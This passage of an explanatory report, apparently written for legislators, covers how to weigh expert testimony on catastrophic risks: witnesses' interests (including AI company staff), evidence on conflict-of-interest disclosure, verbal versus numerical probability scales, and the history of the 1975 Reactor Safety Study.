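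Competition fails if the company alone has the results and members don't know how many tests it ran. It also fails if both sides want to hide the same thing. An AI company and a campaigner may both want the public to think the company's new model is extremely powerful, in which case neither would mention a test in which the model did badly. Competition may also fail when the question is about a disaster in 2080, because there may be no decisive document for anyone to show.

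### Testimony against interest

People tend to give extra weight to a statement that hurts the person who makes it. The weight it deserves depends on how likely the witness was to make it if it is true, divided by how likely they were to make it if it is false. A lawmaker can update the probability that the statement is true by converting it to odds and multiplying by this ratio.

In this invented example, members begin a hearing believing there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An engineer whose career would suffer if she raised an alarm would raise one 40% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her alarm is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real, and hearing it should move the members' odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A campaigner whose organization exists to raise alarms would raise one 96% of the time if the danger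 were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. That alarm is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so on its own it should move the members from 10% to about 12%.

| Witness and message | If the danger is real | If it isn't | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer raises an alarm | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Engineer reassures | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% |
| Campaigner raises an alarm | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
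| Campaigner reassures | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | 2% |

The campaigner's reassurance is the most informative of these messages because it is so unexpected. A committee that dismissed her in advance as biased would miss it.

An alarm may be weaker evidence than it seems if many people could have raised it. In a hypothetical company of 2,000 employees, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public alarm this year if the danger isn't real and a 4 in 1,000 chance if it is. Any particular employee's alarm is four times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one employee resigns in alarm is 86% without the danger and almost 100% with it. News that "somebody quit in alarm" is therefore only about 1.16 times as likely if the danger is real, and it raises a 10% probability to about 11%. The committee would learn much more from the number of people who quit. It should expect about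 two if the danger isn't real and about eight if it is.

Members should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two engineers reached their conclusions separately, the ratios multiply to 16 and the probability rises to 64%. If both are repeating what they heard at the same meeting, the probability should stay close to 31%.

### What AI witnesses stand to gain

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that AI could kill everyone. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the reporter Amrith Ramkumar thought the warning drew so much attention partly because Coxon was quitting the industry and no longer had "skin in the game". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk.

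A resignation is some evidence of sincerity, because the person gives up a well-paid job. It is much weaker evidence that the person is right, since sincere people can be wrong, and AI companies have enough employees that a few would probably resign in alarm whether or not the alarm was justified. Former staff also keep some interests. They may still own shares, which would make raising an alarm more costly to them, or they may be raising money for a campaign or a rival company.

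Testimony from current staff is harder to interpret because an alarm can help their employer. Ramkumar described the charge by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and others that Anthropic's warnings advertise its products, help it raise money and amount to regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as a license that only large companies can afford. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction also draws policymakers' attention away from harms that AI has already caused.

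Reassurance can help a company too, by making new rules less likely and customers less nervous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that almost anything AI companies say about their technology sounds suspicious. If they say it may become vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

A committee can partly test the charge of regulatory capture by asking the witness which law she wants. If a company warns of catastrophe and then asks for an expensive license that it could get more easily than its rivals, the warning may well serve its interests. Capture is a less convincing explanation if the company asks for a limit that would delay its own next model. The committee can apply the same test to people who make the charge, such as Sacks, who is a venture capitalist, because many technology investors would gain from light regulation.

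| Witness | What an alarm could bring | What reassurance could bring | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Publicity, or rules that hurt smaller rivals | Lighter rules, calmer customers | Which limits on your own company would you support? |
| Former staff | Attention, or money for a new organization | A higher value for the shares they kept | What do you still own, and what did you sign when you left? |
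| Investors | Excitement about how powerful the product is | Lighter rules for companies they own | Which of your holdings would this bill affect? |
| Academics | Grants and citations for work on risk | Industry grants, or a name as a level-headed skeptic | Who pays for your research, and what have you predicted? |
| Campaigners | Donations and influence | Usually little, unless their donors favor AI | Who are your largest donors, and what would change your mind? |

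Most of these people can benefit in some way from either raising an alarm or offering reassurance, so members can't infer the ratio from a witness's job title. They have to ask what the witness would gain from the particular claim, and they will often have to guess.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can discount what they hear. Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy with 147 students in an experiment on guessing the value of coins in jars. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for the estimators. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, others when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with a conflict, a bold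 note under the suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator.

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion (the jars averaged $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50, so their errors grew and they earned less. Individual guesses were further off than the average in the last column, which looks accurate because people tended to underestimate the jars' value, and this happened to cancel the advisers' exaggeration.

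Cain recognized that this underestimation was a weakness of the experiment, since discounting inflated advice could move an estimator away from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,000. In a later repeat, with slight changes for the estimators, disclosure again made the advice more biased.

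*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) discusses two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect listeners to discount what they say. In a follow-up, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure did exaggerate more, but a smaller group became more restrained. Advisers may also feel that misleading someone is less wrong once that person has been warned, and participants in another follow-up judged it that way.

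Disclosure can also make listeners more likely to follow biased advice. In experiments that Sah describes, people chose between two lotteries, one of which was worth more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser with a hidden conflict recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people took it. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, because although they trusted the advice less, they didn't want to deprive the adviser of the reward. This probably matters less in a hearing, where members often gain from confronting a witness, than in a private meeting between a lobbyist and a member who likes him.

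People can also mistake a disclosed bias for expertise. Researchers showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon who explained the treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias toward surgery, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. An engineer who tells a committee "I own shares because I helped to build this system" might become more persuasive in the same way.

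### When disclosure helps

Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on who reveals the conflict and whether people can reconsider after the adviser leaves. In the lottery experiment, 52% of people took the bad advice when a third party revealed the conflict, compared with 84% when the adviser revealed it in person. Giving people a chance to change their minds after the adviser had left reduced the share who took the advice from 88% to 50%. These results suggest that committee staff should publish a witness's interests before the hearing, and that members should decide some time after it.

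A disclosure requirement can also lead experts to avoid conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help people estimate how many dots in a grid were filled in. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. It was about 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 too high without it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded high estimates. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average advice was then 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 too high without it.

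The effect of disclosure may also depend on the adviser's profession. In Sah's studies of working professionals, disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put the client first, because it reminded advisers of that norm, but made advice worse where self-interest was the norm. AI researchers testifying to a legislature have no settled professional norm of this kind, so it is hard to predict how disclosure would affect their testimony.

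Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favorable results on disclosure apply to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients and have reputations to protect.

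In a field trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some patients received a letter before their appointment disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry. More than half of the recipients knew about the ties afterward, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did. They may have ignored the warning because finding another doctor is difficult. A committee can invite another witness much more easily.

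Hearing a second witness who has no conflict may be a committee's best option. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if they received both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the biased advice was clearly off. A committee can meet the first two conditions by seating the two witnesses together and publishing both sets of interests. It can't arrange the third, and when nobody can check a probability, the bias may never be obvious.

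None of these experiments tested legislators, who have staff, political goals and long experience with lobbyists. The results give good reason to doubt that disclosure alone corrects bias. They are a weak argument for keeping interests secret, because without disclosure members wouldn't know which witnesses to question about their stakes or which other witnesses to seat beside them.

### What the current rules ask for

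The rules for hearings and for expert panels differ greatly in what they require.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House "Truth in Testimony" | Nongovernmental witnesses | Disclose certain government money and fiduciary roles | Shares, private donors, agreements that limit speech |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Panels that advise the president or federal agencies | Balanced membership, mostly open meetings | Finances of members who represent an industry or group |
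| National Academies policy | Members of their study committees | No current conflict, unless it is unavoidable and public | Past jobs, possible future jobs, most financial details |
| UK select committee practice | Committee members and specialist advisers | Declare relevant interests | Interests of witnesses whom nobody asks |

The House rule requires witnesses who appear in a nongovernmental capacity to submit a résumé and disclose federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments. Knowingly giving the committee false information or concealing information from it is a crime, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee form (2021). In 2021 the House also began asking whether witnesses are fiduciaries of any organization with a financial interest in the hearing's subject (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for an organization,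 such as a director.

Under this rule, a witness who sits on an AI company's board would have to disclose it. A former engineer who owns $5 million of the company's shares wouldn't necessarily have to disclose them, because owning shares doesn't make someone a fiduciary. A campaigner wouldn't have to name the foundation that pays her salary. Both omissions matter more for AI than for a subject such as defense, where the government is the main source of money.

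Even the disclosure rule on foreign money has gaps. Witnesses have to disclose only payments related to the hearing's subject, and they decide for themselves which payments are related. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a watchdog group's review of forms filed with three House committees, found that the rule misses some potential foreign conflicts of interest. Responsible Statecraft also complains that Congress has no way to make nongovernmental witnesses comply.

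The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside panels that advise the executive branch to have a fair balance of viewpoints, but it doesn't apply to hearings. Separate ethics laws apply to people who serve on these panels as individual experts. They usually have to report their shares and outside jobs, and can't work on matters that would affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. People who serve as representatives of a company, union or other group are generally exempt, because they're expected to argue for its interests. The experts' financial disclosures are usually confidential, so neither Congress nor the public can see what an adviser owns. Such secrecy can damage trust, as the World Health Organization learned when critics attacked its advisers' industry ties after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

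The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, are stricter about who may serve on their panels. They exclude people with a current conflict of interest unless the panel needs them and the Academies disclose the conflict publicly. They distinguish a conflict from a strong opinion, and balance opinions by choosing members who disagree with each other. Excluding people with conflicts seems sensible for a panel that writes a report together, but it would be a bad rule for hearings because it would keep out most people who know how a company's systems work. The policy also focuses on current interests, so it could admit a scientist who sold her shares last month.

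In Britain, select committee members and the specialist advisers they appoint must declare relevant interests. Ordinary witnesses have no standard disclosure form like the House's, so what the public learns about their interests depends largely on what committees ask and what witnesses volunteer.

These rules don't routinely require witnesses to disclose non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticize a company. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign one, though the company said it had never done so. A former employee bound by such an agreement might give a committee a calm account of the company's safety work without members knowing that she had promised not to criticize it. Her lack of criticism would then be very weak evidence that nothing was wrong. In Britain, parliamentary privilege should protect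 her from a lawsuit over evidence she gives to a select committee. In the United States, a subpoena might make it easier for her to speak, because she could say the law compelled her.

A House committee could fix much of this without waiting for the whole chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* explains that committees may add requirements of their own if these don't conflict with House rules. The Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, also asks witnesses whether they are registered foreign agents. For a hearing on AI, a committee could add these questions:

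1. Do you or members of your household own shares, options or other stakes worth more than $10,000 in a company that this bill would affect? Would you expect their value to rise or fall if the bill passed?
2. Who have been the five largest funders of your work or organization over the past three years?
3. Does any agreement limit what you can say about a company or other organization, or did you give up money to avoid signing one?
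4. Are you discussing a job, a contract or an investment with anyone who has a stake in this subject?

Lawmakers need to ask whether a bill would raise or lower the value of a witness's shares, because owning shares can make testimony more credible. If a witness with $5 million of shares in an AI company warns of a risk and supports a bill that she expects to halve the shares' value, members have a reason to take her warning more seriously. If she holds shares in a rival that would benefit from the bill, they have a reason to take it less seriously.

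Some witnesses might refuse to give these details, particularly if their agreements are confidential. The committee could let them answer "I can't say" and publish that answer. It should also announce the questions well before it chooses witnesses. An expert deciding whether to accept a consulting contract would then know she may have to explain it in public.

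## Words or numbers for stating a risk

Committee members who know a witness's interests still have to work out how large a risk she is describing. Witnesses often give a likelihood in words, such as "unlikely" (a verbal probability). People can agree on the words while having very different odds in mind.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about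 20% to about 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that matched five phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some people in the agencies liked the chart, others laughed at it or objected, and Kent gave up on getting everyone to adopt a fixed vocabulary. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

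A similar misunderstanding may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to an account cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), General Gray thought people had misread the word "fair" in the military chiefs' assessment of the plan, and in 1977 he was still troubled that he had not insisted on numbers.

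### Three official scales

Several organizations now do what Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out its scale in the directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used the scale in the third column since *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set it out.

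| US intelligence | UK intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
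| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. A committee that hears from an intelligence official and a climate scientist could therefore get different words for the same probability. Witnesses from AI companies, universities and campaign groups have no common scale.

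The ranges on the climate panel's scale overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for an exactly even chance. Only the climate panel has a separate term for risks below 1%.

### Likelihood and confidence

All three organizations separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence behind the estimate. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a valve fails in an emergency at 10% because 10 of 100 valves failed in tests, and another also says 10% because 1 of 10 failed. If the next valve tested fails, the first engineer's figure rises to 11 in 101, or about 11%, and the second's to 2 in 11, or about 18%. The first engineer therefore had better grounds for confidence in the 10% estimate.

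The British guidance also says that confidence can show how susceptible a judgment is to change. For a committee deciding whether to act now or pay for more research, waiting may be worthwhile if confidence is low and a study could be finished before the danger arrives. Low confidence doesn't mean the danger is improbable, so it isn't a reason to treat the estimate as zero.

People can easily confuse confidence with likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" combines a word that sounds large with one that sounds small. The US directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Its 2007 version asked for confidence levels without defining them, and agencies used them inconsistently, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University. The climate panel rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very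 high", based on the evidence and the agreement among sources, and tells its authors that these aren't probabilities. But *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the panel has kept its system unchanged since 2010 despite criticism that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

The panel's guidance also warns authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean "we don't know". A witness who says "fifty-fifty" may mean either, so a member should ask which.

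### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the climate panel's scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from a panel report, a few of them slightly altered, and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look up the official meanings of the verbal terms in a table. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the verbal term in each sentence. One of these groups saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower one.

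| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, participants' median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely". A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. The table of meanings helped only a little, which suggests that a glossary at the back of a committee report would help little too.

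The researchers then ran a larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people interpreted the statements as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the panel did, and this rose to 40% when they were given the numbers. Printing the numbers beside the words also made interpretations more similar across languages.

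That is an improvement, but most people still gave answers outside the official range. The measure is strict, since an answer of 89% for "very likely" counts as wrong. The official definitions may also be part of the problem. Budescu describes a reanalysis in which definitions based on how Americans ordinarily use the words matched 40% of Australian and British answers, compared with 26% for the panel's own definitions. Some of this gain may have come from widening the narrowest ranges, which made them easier to match.

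*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' probability scale to 924 people, and again found that numbers in the text helped. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that research consistently criticizes using words alone.

### What rounding costs

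Even if everyone knew the official scale, a word would still hide differences within its range. On the US scale, an analyst who puts an event's probability at 22% and one who puts it at 44% would both write "unlikely", though the second thinks the event is twice as likely. If a reader assumes the middle of the range, 32.5%, the expected Brier score worsens by about 0.011 in the first case and 0.013 in the second.

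These losses matter only if experts can distinguish 22% from 44%. Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of precision with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the forecasters' percentages to match common verbal categories, including the ones recommended to intelligence analysts, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The extra detail in the original percentages contained real information, so the researchers recommend adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions.

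Anyone who says that experts' judgments about complicated political events are too vague for numbers now has to explain why rounding made so many of them less accurate. But the tournament's questions had answers that people could check, so the result doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from a 4% chance.

### The case for words

The British guidance avoids figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and readers might think the judgments more precise than they are. That is a good reason for a witness not to say 12.4%, but it is a weak objection to ranges. On the British scale, "likely" already stands for about 55 to 75%, so writing "55 to 75%" is no more precise than writing "likely". The climate panel's guidance prefers a numerical range to a word when there is enough information to give one.

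Many experts are also more comfortable with words, which Budescu says most people find more natural. In The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence analyst complains that the US scale makes analysts "split hairs" in five-point steps, though five of its seven ranges are at least ten points wide. The analyst also writes that colleagues are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, but adds in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time, which suggests the words alone weren't clear enough.

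Words can also hide disagreement. Three panel members who put a risk at 60%, 75% and 90% can all sign a report that describes it as "likely". This helps the panel finish, but lawmakers would learn more from the three figures. If a panel can agree only on a word, it should say so in its report.

A more serious worry is that people will quote a number without its caveats. Kent describes tables of weapons estimates that rested largely on guesswork. His office feared that someone would separate them from the warnings in the text, so it printed a red notice across them that nobody should use them without the full warnings. A committee that publishes "10%" can expect to see it in headlines without the range, the date or the dissenting experts. But journalists can also quote "a serious possibility" out of context, which gives readers even less information. The best protection is probably to put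 the range and the period in the same sentence as the number, so that it is harder to quote the number alone.

Officials may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty slightly reduced trust in the figures and their source, mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Numerical ranges had little effect on trust. The experiments tested uncertainty about facts, on subjects such as immigration and global warming, so the results may not apply to disaster forecasts.

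Evidence on whether numbers make forecasters more credible is mixed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when forecasters had given an event a low probability, people thought better of those who had used numbers if the event happened, and of those who had used words if it didn't. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. A cautious official therefore has no general reason to avoid numbers, although words may occasionally make a forecaster more credible.

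Kent conceded that some readers ignore precise language no matter how carefully an analyst chooses it. For those readers, putting a word beside the number does no harm and may help.

### How words protect an interested witness

Suppose a witness tells a committee that each of ten kinds of accident "may well" happen within five years, and three of them do. He was well calibrated if he meant 30%, but exaggerated badly if he meant 80%. Because he never gave a number, he can decide afterward which he meant, and the committee can't apply a scoring rule to his record. If he had said 80% each time, his average Brier score would have been 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

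Kent thought his own colleagues did this, perhaps without realizing it, by looking for wording that sounds definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He had in mind phrases such as "serious possibility", and verbs such as "appears" and "suggests" that leave it unclear who is making the judgment.

Vague language may also make a witness more biased. *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) reports an experiment on accounting judgments, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. Participants gave more biased assessments in words than in numbers, yet considered the verbal ones easier to justify. Someone who called a good outcome "somewhat possible" could later claim that the phrase meant something else. The experiment didn't involve testimony, but a company executive or campaigner before a committee has a similar temptation.

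A witness can also choose words that hint at what lawmakers should do. A witness who thinks a dam has a 15% risk of failing could say "there is a chance that the dam will fail", which encourages action, or "the dam is unlikely to fail", which encourages delay. Collins and Mandel found that words convey such implied recommendations more clearly than numbers do. A witness who is asked for a number can still give advice, but members can more easily see that advice as a separate claim.

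If a witness says she can't put a number on a risk, a member can ask whether it is more or less than 1 in 10, then whether it is more or less than 1 in 100. Two answers may be enough to establish a range, and this takes well under five minutes. Staff can ask for an exact figure in writing later. Some witnesses use vague words because they have no idea what the risk is, and they should be free to say so. A member can still ask what evidence would let them give a range.

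### Very small risks

Verbal scales are weakest for rare disasters. "Remote chance" on the British scale covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in a million. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 40,000 at the first probability and one at the second.

"Non-zero" and "cannot be ruled out" are even less informative, since they are true of almost anything. Kent gives the example of a ten-horse race that any horse could possibly win, "even the one with three legs". He wanted analysts to save "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all, and never to strengthen it with adjectives. Used that way, the word warns readers about an event without misleading them about its odds. But interested experts on either side can exploit the ordinary use. A campaigner can say that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and a company can agree and add that nobody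 can rule out an asteroid strike either. A committee should ask both for an upper limit on the probability.

The number's format also matters. Asking for "1 in X" with examples can produce far smaller answers than asking for a percentage, as the experiment with odds in the section on writing questions showed. Small risks can be misread in either format. Readers can miss a zero in 0.01%, and someone who notices only the large number can mistake "1 in 10,000" for a bigger risk than "1 in 1,000". A committee comparing several risks can avoid the second mistake by using the same denominator throughout, such as 1 in 10,000, 10 in 10,000 and 50 in 10,000. For a single risk, it can print both the percentage and the odds.

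A small probability also means little without a time period. Official documents published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) show that Britain's National Risk Assessment included hazards with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Another inquiry document shows that the National Security Risk Assessment generally used a threshold of 1 in 100,000 in the next year. If the risk is the same every year, these thresholds are practically identical, although the first looks five times as high.

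Even one country's current risk register can mix periods. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, while a 10% chance over two years is about 5.1%. To convert a constant yearly risk *p* into the risk over *n* years, an analyst can use:

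1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 1% yearly risk becomes 22% over 25 years if it stays the same each year. This calculation is wrong for dangers that grow or shrink over time, which may include those from AI, so for these the committee should ask experts directly about the risk over the whole period.

### How a committee could state its finding

A committee's report should state the event, the period, any conditions, the range of answers, the confidence in them and the dissent. For a small risk, the report may be better without a verbal label. On the US scale, a 2% chance of a reactor meltdown is "almost no chance", which could make a serious danger sound negligible.

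Here is an invented finding for a new reactor. Its first sentence gives the event, period and range, and the confidence statement comes separately, as the US directive requires:

> We asked nine experts how likely the reactor's core is to melt, even partly, between January 1, 2030, and December 31, 2039, assuming that the plant opens on time. Seven put the probability at 1 to 5%, and the median of all nine answers was 2%, or 1 in 50, for the whole ten years. The experts have low confidence in these figures because nobody has operated a reactor of this design. One of the other two experts, who works for the manufacturer, said 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, because the reactor can cool itself without power. The other, who works for a group that opposes the plant, said 15% because she doubts that the cooling system would survive an earthquake.

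## Nuclear safety: what formal elicitation achieved

In the early 1970s, the US Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies owe the public after an accident. No large commercial reactor had ever melted down, so lawmakers had no accident record to consult. In August 1972, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the agency had begun its own study of the risk. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had a stake in the result.

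### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work, which came out in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. A 1957 government report had estimated the worst damage an accident could do, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of an accident from the probabilities that individual parts would fail. They drew event trees, which start with a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch according to which safety systems then work, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

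In an invented example, a cooling system fails if both of its pumps break down or the power goes out. Each pump fails 1% of the time and the power fails 0.1% of the time. If these failures are independent, the system fails about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.11% of the time. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, a pipe burst without cooling should happen about once in 900,000 years.

The team used records of how often parts failed where they had them, and relied on simplified models and engineers' opinions elsewhere. They concluded that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, and that most melts would harm few people.

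The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors that year, went further in its press release. It claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the NRC, quoted these claims in a statement to Congress. People who wanted to show that reactors were extremely safe often quoted the study's short Executive Summary. Rasmussen himself did so, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

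### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics of the study, past defenders and people new to the dispute. One worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body.

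After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It had too little data on many parts, used some faulty statistics, and dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. Other choices overstated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

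The reviewers accepted subjective probabilities in principle, noting that racetrack odds are subjective and match the results remarkably well. But bettors see thousands of races, and nobody had seen a large reactor melt down. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years in total, enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only meltdown rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever show with much confidence that the true rate was far below that limit.

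Lewis and his colleagues also criticized how the study had handled outside comments. It had received more than 1,800 pages of them, and had ignored or evaded some of the good ones. Its calculations were so hard to follow that few outsiders could check them. The reviewers had some sympathy, since people with no expertise or evidence were also sending in "peer comments", but they thought that part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality". Lewis also told the NRC that the study's summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and wasn't a summary at all.

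The power industry had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study probably overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by a factor of less than 4. Lewis's group, which included an EPRI employee, thought nobody could know that.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported the method and let staff use the study to compare designs or rank the ways an accident might happen, but not as the main basis for a decision. Anyone who asked for the summary would also get the Lewis report.

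News reports left out much of this nuance. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) overstated what the agency had done, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that opponents of nuclear energy had received a "psychological boost". If a legislature oversells an estimate, it may later find it hard to keep using the parts that were sound.

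### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant leaked out, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, human error and disturbances to normal operation among the important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and his colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this ranking. The study had identified the kind of accident that happened, but regulators made too little use of this finding while they argued about the study's estimate of total risk.

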